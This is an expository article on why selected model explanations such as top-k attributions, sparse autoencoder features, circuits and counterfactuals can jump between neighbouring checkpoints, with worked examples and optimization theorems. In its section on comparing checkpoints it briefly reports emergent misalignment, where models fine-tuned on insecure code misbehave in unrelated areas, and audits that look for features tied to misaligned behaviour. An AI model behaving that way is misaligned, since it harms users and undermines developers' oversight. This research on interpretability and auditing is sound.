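# Discontinuous Explanations and the Comparison of Model Checkpoints

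## What does it mean to select an explanation, and why compare checkpoints?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies why a model produces the outputs it does. A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets through many small corrections. Large language models have billions of parameters, and a person learns almost nothing by reading them one by one. Researchers therefore compute explanations, such as the words in a prompt that mattered most to an answer, or the change to a loan application that would have turned a refusal into an approval. These explanations are short because a rule selects a few items and drops the rest. A very small change in the model may cause the rule to replace one item with another, even though the model's outputs barely change.

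This matters most to people who compare checkpoints. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters at one point in training, or one released version of the model. Developers save many during the first long training run and produce more by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on smaller, more specific data, such as medical questions and answers. Neighbouring checkpoints often compute almost the same thing. Someone who explains two of them wants the explanations to differ about as much as the models do, but many popular methods don't guarantee this.

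### Scoring and selecting

Most explanation methods work in two stages. They first give every candidate a numerical score, often an attribution, which estimates how much one part of the input or one component inside the model contributed to an output. A selection rule then turns the scores into a report, for example by keeping the ten highest or the smallest set that passes some test. The candidates it keeps are the selected set. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) describe the stages separately, with a selection procedure that takes the scores and settings such as a sparsity threshold and outputs the explanation. The analyst chooses these settings, so the result depends on those choices as well as on the model.

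*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the usual reason for including only some features in an explanation. If hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can take in why the model made it, even if they can inspect every weight. Lawmakers reached a similar conclusion about credit decisions long before. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) uses the term "feature-highlighting explanations" for both a family of computer-science methods and the reasons that US law requires lenders to give, because both show a person a few features and withhold the others.

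One template covers a wide range of methods. Write θ for the parameters of a checkpoint and x for the input. The explanation of model θ at input x is the candidate S that maximises an objective F(S; θ, x) over an allowed set C(θ, x):

S*(θ, x) ∈ arg max F(S; θ, x), over all S in C(θ, x).

Here "arg max" means the candidates that reach the maximum, not the maximum value itself. The formula uses ∈ ("belongs to") instead of an equals sign because several candidates may tie. A method that minimises a quantity also fits if F is the negative of that quantity.

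### Five methods in the template

**Top-k attribution** is the simplest case. It scores each input feature, such as a word or a table column, and reports the k features with the highest scores. The allowed set contains every group of k features, and the objective is the sum of a group's scores, which the k highest-scoring features maximize. The cutoff is the lowest score in the selected group, and a feature outside the group must exceed it to enter.

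**Sparse linear surrogates** replace a complicated model, near one input, with a simple model that a person can read. LIME (Ribeiro and colleagues) makes many altered copies of the input, such as a text with some words missing, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The allowed set contains the linear formulas with at most K non-zero weights, and the objective is the negative weighted squared error. An exact search is intractable, so LIME picks K features with Lasso, a regression that drives most weights to zero, and then fits the weights of those K features by least squares.

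**TopK sparse autoencoders** apply selection inside the model. While a language model processes a piece of text, each layer produces a vector of numbers, the activation, at every position. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that writes this activation as a weighted sum of a few learned directions. The directions are the SAE features, and a feature is active on an input when its weight there is not zero. In the version of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an encoder computes one score per feature from the activation h and keeps only the k largest:

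z = TopK(W_enc(h − b_pre)),

where W_enc is a learned matrix and b_pre a learned offset. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the weights z. In the template, the allowed set holds all groups of at most k features, and the objective is again the sum of scores. The selection is severe: the public SAEs that Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, describes for the small language model Pythia-70M keep 16 of 32,768 features at each position. Other SAEs use other rules. A ReLU rule keeps every positive score, and a JumpReLU rule keeps each score above that feature's own threshold. Under both, features do not compete for places, whereas under TopK one feature can drop out because another's score has risen.

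**Circuit discovery** treats the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges carry the output of one component into another. A circuit is a subgraph that a researcher selects as responsible for a behaviour. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced an algorithm called ACDC, which works backwards from the output and deletes an edge whenever the deletion adds less than a threshold τ to the divergence between the subgraph's predictions and the full model's. Its aim can be read as finding the smallest subgraph that stays close enough to the full model, with the negative of the number of edges as the objective. ACDC processes one edge at a time and never revisits an edge, so it only approximates that optimum. Edge attribution patching is a faster method that uses gradients to estimate a score for every edge. The analyst keeps the highest-scoring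 edges, just as top-k attribution keeps the highest-scoring words. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that ACDC selected 68 of 32,000 edges on a task where GPT-2 Small must complete a date with a later year. It adds that researchers typically report such a circuit as a single fixed object.

**Counterfactual explanations** concern only the input. They identify the closest input to the actual one that would receive a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. The allowed set holds every input that the model would decide the other way, and the objective is the negative of the distance from the actual input. Their preferred distance divides the change in each feature by that feature's typical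 spread and adds up the results, which favours counterfactuals that alter only a few features. Because the search can get stuck, they start it from several random points and keep the best result. The other results can also be good counterfactuals, a little further from the actual input.

The five methods differ in how the checkpoint affects the selection. For top-k attribution and the TopK SAE, the allowed groups are the same for every checkpoint, and changing θ changes the scores. For counterfactuals, the distance between two applicants does not depend on the model, and changing θ moves the boundary of the allowed set. The smallest faithful circuit is like a counterfactual in this respect. The conditions under which the answer jumps depend on this difference.

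By contrast, the full gradient is an explanation with no selection. It is a vector with one entry per input feature, and each entry gives the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes. It includes every feature, whatever the size of its entry, so if an update changes every entry slightly, the explanation changes slightly. But this explanation is long, and Ribeiro and colleagues remark that a gradient vector may or may not be interpretable, depending on how many features matter. Highlighting the ten largest entries reintroduces selection.

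### Who compares checkpoints

An explanation of one checkpoint can show why that model gave a particular output, but not what an update changed. Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that explanations of behavioural shifts should therefore be about the difference between two checkpoints.

Such comparisons are most immediately useful to developers, because fine-tuning can have unintended effects. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated areas. To look for the cause, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) ran the same SAE on GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activation increased. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) refines the comparison by adding a second model, fine-tuned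 on harmless data from the same domain, so that shifts due to the domain cancel out. For each domain, it then keeps the 200 features with the largest increase and the 200 with the largest decrease. Features are therefore selected twice, first by the SAE at every position and then by the ranking, which excludes the 201st feature even if its shift is almost as large as the 200th's.

Companies have begun to compare checkpoints before releases. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* compares an earlier training snapshot with the final model and identifies SAE features that grew more active on tests for misaligned behaviour. It recommends making white-box audits, which inspect a model's internals, a standard part of safety evaluation before release.

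An outside auditor makes the same comparison but hopes to find no relevant change. The auditor has usually examined the old version and wants to know whether that examination still holds for the new one. Ciaperoni and colleagues want companies to make comparative audits a condition of releasing major updates in high-stakes settings. They also want regulators to require an assessment of whether each update is a "substantial" modification, with further reporting if it is. An unstable explanation can cause a false alarm over an update that changed nothing important, and after enough false alarms people stop investigating the real ones.

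Researchers who study training instead want the history of a mechanism. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra criticised the habit of analysing only the final state of a model. A structure in a finished network may be a leftover that served a purpose early in training and serves none now, and researchers cannot tell without looking at earlier checkpoints. For example, Saphra's co-authors had trained text classifiers repeatedly from different random seeds, which fix the random choices made in training, and found that the results fell into clusters. The clusters might have been different solutions, or one of them might have held the slower runs. Telling these possibilities apart required checkpoints from within the runs, which showed that some runs did get trapped while others moved on to the better cluster.

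Comparing seeds, comparing checkpoints, and altering the input therefore provide three different kinds of evidence. In the template, altering the input changes x but not θ. Training from a new seed produces an entirely different θ, even if the two models end up behaving alike. Consecutive checkpoints of one run differ by only a small change in θ. An explanation method that is unstable under one of these changes may be stable under another, and most published measurements of instability concern only one of the three.

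### One refusal, two lists of reasons

People encounter selected explanations when they are refused credit, because a US lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, sets no fixed number of reasons but says that disclosing more than four is "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". It accepts several ways of choosing them. In one, the lender takes applicants who only just passed, averages their points on each factor, and lists the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest below those averages. The shortfall is each factor's score, and the selection rule is to keep the four factors with the largest shortfalls.

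Suppose a lender updates its model from checkpoint A to checkpoint B. The two checkpoints make the same decisions on a large file of past applications. Both reject one applicant, who falls 43.3 points short of the just-passing group under each. The table lists the applicant's shortfalls, using invented numbers, under A, B and a checkpoint C that the lender might have produced instead.

| Factor | Shortfall at A | Shortfall at B | Shortfall at C |
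|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limit in use | 14.0 | 14.0 | 12.0 |
| Late payments | 11.0 | 11.1 | 9.3 |
| Length of credit history | 8.0 | 7.9 | 7.0 |
| Recent credit applications | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| Length of employment | 5.1 | 5.2 | 11.0 |
| Total | 43.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 |

Under A, the fourth reason on the notice is recent credit applications. Under B, it is length of employment. An applicant would read the first as advice to hold off on new credit cards and the second as advice to stay in the job. Yet no shortfall moved by more than 0.1 points. The gap at A, which is the difference between the lowest selected score and the highest unselected one, was only 0.1, and the update was just large enough to reverse the order.

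Checkpoint C gives the same four reasons as B, but the weight of employment has more than doubled, so an applicant with a clean record and a new job could fail where A would have passed them. An auditor who has only the notices sees one reason replaced by another with both B and C, and can't tell whether the model changed or only the selection of reasons did.

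## When does the selected explanation jump?

The lender's notice changed because two shortfalls were 0.1 points apart and the update reversed their order. Parametric optimization, the branch of mathematics that studies how the best answer to a problem changes with the problem's data, covers such cases. A selected explanation can jump because two candidates tie and swap places, or because the boundary of the allowed set moves and excludes the best candidate.

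### Answers that come in sets

An ordinary function gives one output for each input. The explanation template can't promise that, because candidates may tie. It defines a set-valued map, a rule that assigns to each parameter setting θ a set of answers, in this case the set S*(θ) of all the best explanations. (The input x stays fixed for now, so the notation leaves it out.)

To picture such a map, put θ on the horizontal axis and the possible answers on the vertical axis, and mark above each θ every answer that belongs to it. A continuous function appears as an unbroken curve. A set-valued map may also contain vertical strokes and shaded regions, and "unbroken" then splits into two separate properties. Bae, Kim and Kim (2023), in *Universal Approximation of Parametric Optimization via Neural Networks*, define them with a tolerance ε and a distance δ:

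- The map is **upper hemicontinuous** at θ₀ if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, whenever θ is within δ of θ₀, every answer at θ lies within ε of some answer at θ₀.
- The map is **lower hemicontinuous** at θ₀ if, under the same conditions, every answer at θ₀ lies within ε of some answer at θ.

Upper hemicontinuity means that a small change in the parameter cannot introduce answers far from the old ones, while lower hemicontinuity means that it cannot make old answers suddenly vanish. The lecture notes *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025), which call these properties semicontinuity, illustrate the difference with two pictures. The first shows a horizontal line at height 0 that ends, at t = 1, in a vertical line from 0 to 1. Moving slightly left from t = 1 removes every answer on the vertical line except 0 but adds no new ones, so only lower hemicontinuity fails. The second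 shows a shaded square whose right-hand edge shrinks to the single point 0. Moving slightly left from that edge adds answers as far away as 1 but keeps the old answer 0, so only upper hemicontinuity fails.

### Berge's maximum theorem

In 1959 the mathematician Claude Berge proved the result that governs how S*(θ) behaves. It has three hypotheses:

- The objective F(S; θ) is continuous in S and θ together.
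- For every θ, the allowed set C(θ) is non-empty and compact, which for sets of vectors means closed and bounded.
- C is continuous as a set-valued map, meaning both upper and lower hemicontinuous.

Under these hypotheses, the optimal value v(θ), which is the objective value of a best explanation, is continuous in θ. The set of best explanations S*(θ) is non-empty, compact and upper hemicontinuous, but it need not be lower hemicontinuous.

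The smallest example, from Nakayama (2026), *Asymptotic Properties of Support Vector Machines in High-Dimension, Low-Sample-Size Settings*, is the problem of choosing a number S between −1 and 1 to maximise θ × S. The best choice is −1 when θ is negative and 1 when θ is positive, and every choice is equally good when θ = 0. The optimal value, |θ|, is continuous at θ = 0, but the best choice jumps between −1 and 1 as θ changes sign. As Nakayama puts it, the solution may jump, but it always lands in the solution set of the limiting problem.

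The two halves of the proof use different hypotheses, one of which fails for some explanation methods. For the first half, if we take a best answer at θ₀ and move θ slightly, some allowed answer remains close by because C is lower hemicontinuous, and that answer scores almost as well because F is continuous. The optimal value therefore cannot suddenly drop. For the second half, we take best answers at a sequence of settings that approach θ₀. Since C is upper hemicontinuous with compact values, a subsequence of these answers converges to an answer that is allowed at θ₀, and its score is the limit of theirs. The optimal value near θ₀ therefore cannot be well above the value at θ₀. Together, the two halves show that v is continuous and that the limiting answer scores v(θ₀). That answer is therefore one of the best at θ₀, so the set of best answers is upper hemicontinuous.

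Many explanation methods choose from a finite list, such as all groups of ten words in a prompt. If the list is the same at every checkpoint, the hypotheses about C hold automatically, and a direct argument replaces the theorem. Let η be the difference at θ₀ between the highest objective value, v(θ₀), and the next highest distinct value. Because the list is finite, η is positive, and there is a distance δ from θ₀ within which every candidate's objective changes by less than η/2. Within that distance, every candidate that was best at θ₀ stays above v(θ₀) − η/2, and every other candidate stays below it. Therefore, only candidates that were best or tied for best at θ₀ can be selected within δ of θ₀.

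If one candidate is strictly best at θ₀, the explanation stays the same under a small enough update. If the scores change continuously between two checkpoints and the selected candidate is different at the second, at least two candidates must have tied for best at some point along the path.

A better tie-breaking rule doesn't remove the jump. Bae and colleagues give a small linear program that divides a budget of 1 between two uses, one worth θ per unit and the other worth 1. The whole budget should go to the second use when θ is below 1 and to the first when θ is above 1. At θ = 1 any split is optimal, but whichever split a rule picks, the allocation jumps on at least one side of that point. Top-k selection is the same type of problem. In *Fast, Differentiable and Sparse Top-k*, Sander, Puigcerver and colleagues (2023) write it as a linear program over a many-sided solid whose corners correspond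 to the possible selections. The discontinuity makes top-k hard to use inside a network trained with gradients, so they add a penalty term to the program to smooth it out.

### Three features and two places

A case small enough to check by hand shows everything the theorem permits. A method scores three features and reports the best two, with their scores as weights. Along a path from one checkpoint (t = 0) to another (t = 1), the scores are

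a = 0.60, b = 0.41 − 0.02t, c = 0.40 + 0.02t.

| t | b | c | Selected set | Total of the selected scores | Reported weight of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.410 | 0.400 | {a, b} | 1.010 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.405 | 0.405 | {a, b} and {a, c} tie | 1.005 | 0 or 0.405 |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.410 | {a, c} | 1.010 | 0.410 |
| 1 | 0.390 | 0.420 | {a, c} | 1.020 | 0.420 |

Scores b and c are equal when 0.41 − 0.02t = 0.40 + 0.02t, which is at t = 0.25. The total is the larger of 1.01 − 0.02t, for {a, b}, and 1.00 + 0.02t, for {a, c}. It falls linearly until the tie and then rises linearly, without jumping. The total is 1.01 at both t = 0 and t = 0.5, although the two explanations differ.

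The Jaccard overlap of two sets is the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union. Here it falls from 1 to 1/3 at t = 0.25, because {a, b} and {a, c} share one feature out of three. At the same point, the reported weight for c jumps from 0 to 0.405 and the weight for b drops from 0.405 to 0, although no score has moved by more than 0.005 by then.

The fewer items a method keeps, the worse a single swap looks. Replacing one of k items leaves an overlap of (k − 1)/(k + 1), which is 1/3 for two features, 0.6 for the lender's four reasons and about 0.88 for an SAE that keeps 16 features. On a list of four, an overlap of 0.6 reflects the smallest possible change, though it may look like a large change in the model.

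### How much movement is safe

Let g be the gap between the lowest selected score and the highest unselected one. If every score moves by less than g/2, the selected set cannot change.

To prove this, take any selected feature i and any unselected feature j. Before the update, i's score is at least g higher than j's. The update lowers i's score by less than g/2 and raises j's by less than g/2, so i's score is still higher. This holds for every such pair, so the same k features are selected after the update.

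In the example, the gap at t = 0 is 0.01 and each moving score shifts by 0.02t. The rule guarantees that the selection stays the same while each shift is less than half the gap, so 0.02t < 0.005, or t < 0.25. The selection changes at exactly t = 0.25 because the scores of b and c move directly toward each other, so a rule that allowed shifts of more than half the gap would fail here. The rule is often much too cautious. If an update raises all the scores by 5, their order stays the same, although the movement is hundreds of times the gap.

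While the gap describes the whole selection, each candidate also has a margin, which is how far its score must move, with the others held fixed, to change whether it is selected. At t = 0, b and c both have margins of 0.01, equal to the gap, while a's margin is 0.20 because a would have to fall to c's score of 0.40 to lose its place. An update that could remove b may therefore be too small to remove a, so an auditor who cares about one feature should look at that feature's margin. For TopK SAEs, Li adds zero as a second threshold because the selection rule never keeps a negative score.

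Li also proves a version of the half-gap rule in which different scores can have different errors. It applies when someone changes one SAE feature and uses a linear approximation to predict how the scores in the next layer's SAE will respond, with a separate error bound for each score. A feature's predicted selection is certain if its predicted margin is larger than its own bound plus the largest bound among the features on the other side of the cutoff. When all the bounds equal e, the margin must exceed 2e, which is the original half-gap rule. In Li's experiments, a check based on this result settled between 59% and 87% of the selections and was never wrong. Because the check relied on an estimate of how sharply the network curves, these results support its accuracy but don't guarantee it.

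The rule turns into a statement about parameters if the scores cannot change too fast. Suppose that each score is L-Lipschitz in θ, meaning that a move of length d in parameter space changes it by at most L × d. Then two checkpoints receive the same selected set whenever

‖θ′ − θ‖ < g / (2L).

In the example, L is 0.02 per unit of t, and the bound is again 0.25. For a language model, the formula is more useful as an explanation than as a tool, because a valid L must cover the worst direction in which billions of parameters could move and will usually be far too large to certify anything. Anyone who can run both checkpoints can skip L and measure how far the scores moved.

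The rule works better on single scores than on whole sets. The second-best set differs from the best by one swap, so its total is lower by exactly g. If every score can move by e, the total of k scores can move by k × e, so an argument from totals alone would only allow movements below g/(2k). For an SAE that keeps 16 features, that limit is 16 times stricter than necessary. Comparing single scores avoids this because the features that two sets share contribute the same amount to both totals and can be left out.

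### When the boundary of the allowed set moves

The list of candidates has stayed the same so far, but an update changes it for the smallest faithful circuit and for counterfactual explanations.

Suppose a researcher reports the smallest set of edges with a faithfulness of at least 0.90, where faithfulness measures how well the subgraph reproduces the full model's behaviour. At one checkpoint, the researcher reports P, which has 5 edges and a faithfulness of 0.901. The next smallest set that passes is Q, with 12 edges and a faithfulness of 0.96. If a small update lowers P's faithfulness to 0.899 and leaves Q's unchanged, the researcher then reports Q, which may share no edges with P.

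Unlike in the three-feature example, the optimal value, which is the size of the circuit, jumps from 5 to 12. Berge's theorem doesn't prevent this because one of its hypotheses, that the allowed set is lower hemicontinuous, fails here. When P's faithfulness is exactly 0.90, both P and Q are allowed, but immediately afterwards only Q is, and no allowed answer is close to P. The half of the proof that keeps the optimal value from suddenly getting worse depends on that hypothesis.

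Upper hemicontinuity tends to hold in such cases. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* proves that when "at most" or "at least" conditions on continuous functions define the allowed set, a limit of allowed answers is also allowed. This gives upper hemicontinuity if the answers stay in a bounded region. Lower hemicontinuity can fail even when the constraint functions are continuous, as a counterexample in the same notes shows. Three inequalities enclose a thin triangle that has one side on the horizontal axis, between −1 and 0, and one slanting edge. The slanting edge rotates towards the axis, and when the angle reaches zero the allowed set becomes the whole axis from −1 to infinity. The allowed point furthest to the right, up to a limit of 5, is therefore 0 at every positive angle and 5 at angle zero.

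The notes prove that if all the constraints are linear and an update only shifts their limits, without rotating them, the allowed set is lower hemicontinuous as long as it isn't empty. For example, if a lender with a linear scoring formula raises the pass mark by one point, the nearest approved application moves only slightly further away.

Most modern models are not linear, so the region of approved applications can have disconnected parts. Suppose an applicant needs a score of 0.50 for approval. Moving away from the application in some direction, the score rises to a peak of 0.501 at distance 1, dips below 0.50, and passes 0.50 again at distance 4. The nearest counterfactual is about 1 unit away. If an update lowers every score by 0.002, the peak falls to 0.499, and the nearest counterfactual is then about 4 units away. The change suggested to the applicant becomes about four times as large,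 although no score moved by more than 0.002.

The selected explanation can jump when the input changes, just as it can when the model changes. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, describe the useful changes open to a person at input x as a set T(x), which contains the inputs that lie within some distance δ of x, respect constraints such as a fixed age, and give the person enough benefit. A useful explanation points towards some member of T(x). As x varies, members enter and leave at the edges, and T(x) can become empty, in which case Berge's theorem doesn't apply. Ties can also make counterfactuals jump. A person midway between two approved regions has two nearest counterfactuals in opposite directions, and a slight step either way leaves only one of them nearest. Fokkema and colleagues use cases like this to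 prove an impossibility theorem, which limits what any better method could do.

When the constraint moves, the size of the update should be compared with the distance from the threshold. If no set's faithfulness changes by more than e, P remains the answer provided that P starts at least e above 0.90 and every other set of the same size or smaller starts more than e below it. The condition on P is easy to check, but the condition on the other sets usually isn't, since a graph with 32,000 edges has more than 10²⁰ subsets of five edges. A circuit well above the threshold may therefore still be replaced by a smaller one that nobody had examined.

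### Weights that jump and weights that start at zero

When a method selects different features, the numbers it reports may change a lot or only a little. The size of the change depends on the weight a feature receives when it enters the selection.

Under hard selection, such as TopK or a JumpReLU rule with a positive threshold, a feature enters the explanation with its full score as its weight. Under soft selection, the weight grows from zero. With a ReLU rule, for example, a feature whose score rises from just below zero to just above it enters with a weight close to zero.

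The three-feature example can be run again with a soft rule that subtracts 0.405 from each score and keeps whatever is positive.

| t | Hard weights (a, b, c) | Soft weights (a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600, 0.410, 0 | 0.195, 0.005, 0 |
| just before 0.25 | 0.600, 0.405, 0 | 0.195, almost 0, 0 |
| just after 0.25 | 0.600, 0, 0.405 | 0.195, 0, almost 0 |
| 1 | 0.600, 0, 0.420 | 0.195, 0, 0.015 |

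Both rules replace b with c at t = 0.25, and both give a Jaccard overlap of 1/3 between the lists at t = 0 and t = 1. But under the soft rule no weight changes by more than 0.015 over the whole path, an advantage we lose if we compare only the names in the lists.

Li's measurements show the same contrast in real SAEs, although Li intervened on activations rather than updating a model. Features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the weights of TopK SAEs, but only about 5% in a ReLU SAE.

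The best-known form of soft selection is the L1 penalty, on which the Lasso regression is based. To write an activation x as a combination of feature directions, the columns of a matrix D, one minimises

½‖x − Dh‖² + λ‖h‖₁,

where h holds the weights, ‖h‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the solution shrinks every score by λ and sets it to zero if it would change sign. With λ = 0.405 this gives the soft weights in the table.

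Further processing can turn a soft method into a hard one. LIME's final least-squares fit does this because it drops the penalty. In the example, such a fit would restore c's full weight of 0.405 as soon as c entered, so the jump would return.

Soft selection also uses a ranking to decide which feature enters first. In *Performance of ℓ1 Regularization for Sparse Convex Optimization*, Axiotis and Yasuda (2023) start with a penalty so strong that every weight is zero, then relax it slightly. For any strictly convex loss, only the features with the steepest loss gradient can then receive a nonzero weight. If two gradients are almost equal, a tiny update can change which feature enters. Axiotis and Yasuda show that adding features one at a time in this way gives the same choices as a classical greedy algorithm. Each choice changes the gradients that determine the next, so a different choice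 at an early near-tie can alter the rest of the list.

### Why correlated candidates cause trouble

Some problems have no jumps. A function is strictly convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph lies above the graph, as with a bowl that has no flat parts. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. When a strictly convex function is minimised over a convex set, the solution is unique, because the midpoint of two different solutions would also be in the set and would have a lower value than either.

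If the hypotheses of Berge's theorem hold and each θ has exactly one best answer, that answer changes continuously with θ and so cannot jump. Nakayama gives a short proof. As θ approaches θ₀, compactness ensures that every subsequence of the answers has a further subsequence that converges. By upper hemicontinuity, the limit must be a best answer at θ₀. Since there is only one, the whole sequence converges to it.

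A selected explanation that changes continuously with the model can still change quickly. Limiting how fast it changes requires strong convexity, which means that the objective's curvature is at least some positive number m everywhere. If the set of allowed explanations also stays fixed, the selected explanation moves no further than the change in the objective's gradient divided by m. When m is tiny, a very small update can still move the explanation a long way.

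The L1 problem can lack both properties because an SAE has many more features than the activation has dimensions. Different combinations of features can then produce the same Dh, and therefore the same squared error. For example, suppose two feature directions are identical, the activation equals that direction, and λ = 0.2. The optimal weights must sum to 0.8, but the split between them is not determined, so (0.8, 0), (0, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.4) are equally good. A solver's starting point may affect which one it returns.

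However, the lasso rarely has more than one exact solution. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) proves that the solution is unique if the columns that could have nonzero weight are linearly independent, or if all the columns are in general position, which excludes duplicates and other exact alignments. Columns drawn at random from a continuous distribution are in general position with probability one. The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) covers both conditions in exercises.

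Near-duplicates are a more realistic worry. Let the two directions be (0.99995, 0.01) and (0.99995, −0.01), which have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, and let the activation be (1, u) with λ = 0.2 as before. The solution is now unique. As long as both weights are positive, they add up to about 0.8 and differ by 100u. The second feature has all the weight at u = −0.008, and the first has all of it at u = 0.008. Moving the activation by 0.016 therefore shifts a weight of 0.8 from one feature to the other. The shift is continuous, but it would look like a jump if we compared only two checkpoints, one at each end of this range.

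Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe this sensitivity with the Hoffman constant. In general, the constant bounds how far a point can be from satisfying a system of linear inequalities, given the amount by which it violates them. For the L1 problem it bounds how far the weights can move per unit of change in the activation. With A for the set of active features and D_A for their directions, Chaudhry and colleagues give its scaling as

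‖D_Aᶜᵀ D_A‖ / λ_min(D_Aᵀ D_A).

The numerator measures how strongly the inactive features, Aᶜ, overlap with the active ones. The denominator is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products among the active directions. It equals 1 when those directions are at right angles and approaches zero as two of them line up. In the near-duplicate example, it is 0.0002. The constant grows without limit as the features become more correlated.

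Where the L1 solution is unique, the solution map is continuous, however steep, because the penalty keeps the weights in a bounded region and Berge's theorem applies. Chaudhry and colleagues' description of the map as discontinuous is therefore too strong in that case. The sensitivity is also a property of the exact L1 solution, which an SAE only approximates. A ReLU encoder with fixed weights applies one linear map and sets negative outputs to zero, so it can't be steeper than that linear map. The proposed remedy, an elastic-net SAE, adds a quadratic penalty that restores strong convexity, but it also increases shrinkage and spreads weight over groups of similar features.

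### Two checkpoints are not a limit

Continuity describes what happens as changes become arbitrarily small, but an auditor has only a few checkpoints, separated by changes of finite size. *Sequential Stability of the Value Function and the Solution Mapping* (2026) comes closer to this situation because it studies a sequence of approximating problems, each with its own objective and constraints. However, it still studies how the sequence behaves in the limit.

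For two actual checkpoints, the most useful part of the theory is the comparison between the gap and the drift, which is the largest change in any score. Hardly any checkpoint has an exact tie, so the selection is technically continuous at almost every checkpoint. But the selection can still change if the gap is 0.01 and the next checkpoint moves the scores by 0.02. Conversely, a method that jumps at ties may be entirely reliable in a run where gaps are ten times as large as the drift.

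The comparison distinguishes the lender's checkpoints B and C, which led to the same notice. The drift from A to B was 0.1, equal to the gap at A and twice the half-gap rule's limit, so a new reason on the notice was unsurprising. The drift from A to C was 5.9.

The half-gap rule doesn't depend on why the scores moved. It applies to a changed input, a later checkpoint or a model retrained from a new seed, as long as the candidates are the same. The columns in a loan application stay the same after retraining, but the features of two separately trained SAEs differ and must be matched before their scores can be compared. Berge's theorem covers small changes to the input or to θ, but it doesn't cover a new seed, because that isn't a small change in θ.

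Two explanations can differ without a discontinuity between them. Comparing checkpoints that are closer together can help reveal one, because a jump keeps its size however short the step, while a steep change shrinks. In the three-feature example, c's weight changes by 0.420 between t = 0 and t = 1, and still by about 0.405 between t = 0.249 and t = 0.251. For the near-duplicate features, reducing the activation change from 0.016 to 0.0016 reduces the change in weight from 0.8 to 0.08. If training saved no checkpoints in between, a researcher may be unable to tell a jump from a steep change, and both cause much the same practical problem for someone reading the two explanations.

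Sampling noise can change the selected explanation even when the model stays the same. LIME alters the input at random, so a second run on the same checkpoint can select different words. Repeating the explanation several times at each checkpoint shows how much of the difference between checkpoints noise could account for. The half-gap rule also applies here. If noise moves every estimated score by less than half the gap between the exact scores, the selection is the same as it would be with the exact scores.

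One checkpoint may also have several equally good explanations, of which the method reports only one. This can happen without any jump. Reporting every explanation within some tolerance of the best reveals these ties, and it can also remove jumps. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* gives an example that differs from Nakayama's only in its interval, and shows that while the best answer jumps from one end of the interval to the other, the set of near-best answers grows and shrinks continuously. A tolerance helps less when the explanations come from a finite list. With a tolerance of 0.02 in the three-feature example, the method would report both {a, b} and {a, c} from t = 0 until t = 0.75, and then {a, b} would drop out. The reported set still changes abruptly, but only once {a, b} is 0.02 worse than the best.

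## Could a better method avoid the jumps?

Any method that always names one subset of the candidates, and doesn't give every model the same answer, has to jump somewhere. This follows from the topological fact that a continuous map from a connected space to a discrete set is constant. A space is connected if it can't be split into two disjoint, nonempty open sets. The space of all parameter settings of a network is connected because a straight line joins any two of them. A set of answers is discrete if each answer is separate from the rest, as {a, b} and {a, c} are.

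To prove the fact, pick one answer, such as {a, b}. If the method is continuous and returns {a, b} at one setting, it must also return {a, b} at all nearby settings, because no other answer is close. The settings where it returns {a, b} therefore form an open set. By the same reasoning, so do the settings where it returns anything else. These two sets don't overlap and together fill the whole space, so one of them is empty.

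The argument doesn't depend on how a method scores or selects, so it covers methods that nobody has invented yet. It also applies to the straight line between two checkpoints, even if training took a different route, because a researcher could run the method at any point on that line. If the method selects different subsets for the two checkpoints, there is at least one jump somewhere on the line.

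A method can avoid the jumps by reporting soft weights instead of a list of feature names, because the weights change continuously even when the list changes. But an explanation also has to be useful to the person who receives it, and for some models no explanation can be both continuous and useful.

### Advice that has to point somewhere

Fokkema and colleagues treat an explanation as an arrow φ(x) in the space of inputs, with one entry per feature. A person at x reads it as advice about what to change. As before, T(x) is the set of permitted inputs within a distance δ of x that give the person enough benefit, here at least τ. The method is **recourse sensitive** if, at every x where T(x) is not empty,

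φ(x) = α(y − x) for some α > 0 and some y in T(x).

The arrow must point towards at least one change that works, but it can have any length. Where no change works, the arrow can be anything. Counterfactual explanations always meet this condition if they find the nearest sufficient change, so it is easy to satisfy on its own.

The impossibility theorem shows that recourse sensitivity can conflict with continuity. It assumes that the benefit depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change. For some pair of outputs, moving from the first to the second must provide enough benefit, while staying at the first must not. The inputs must also include a line segment longer than δ along which the person is free to move. Under these assumptions, there is a continuous model f for which no method is both recourse sensitive and continuous in x.

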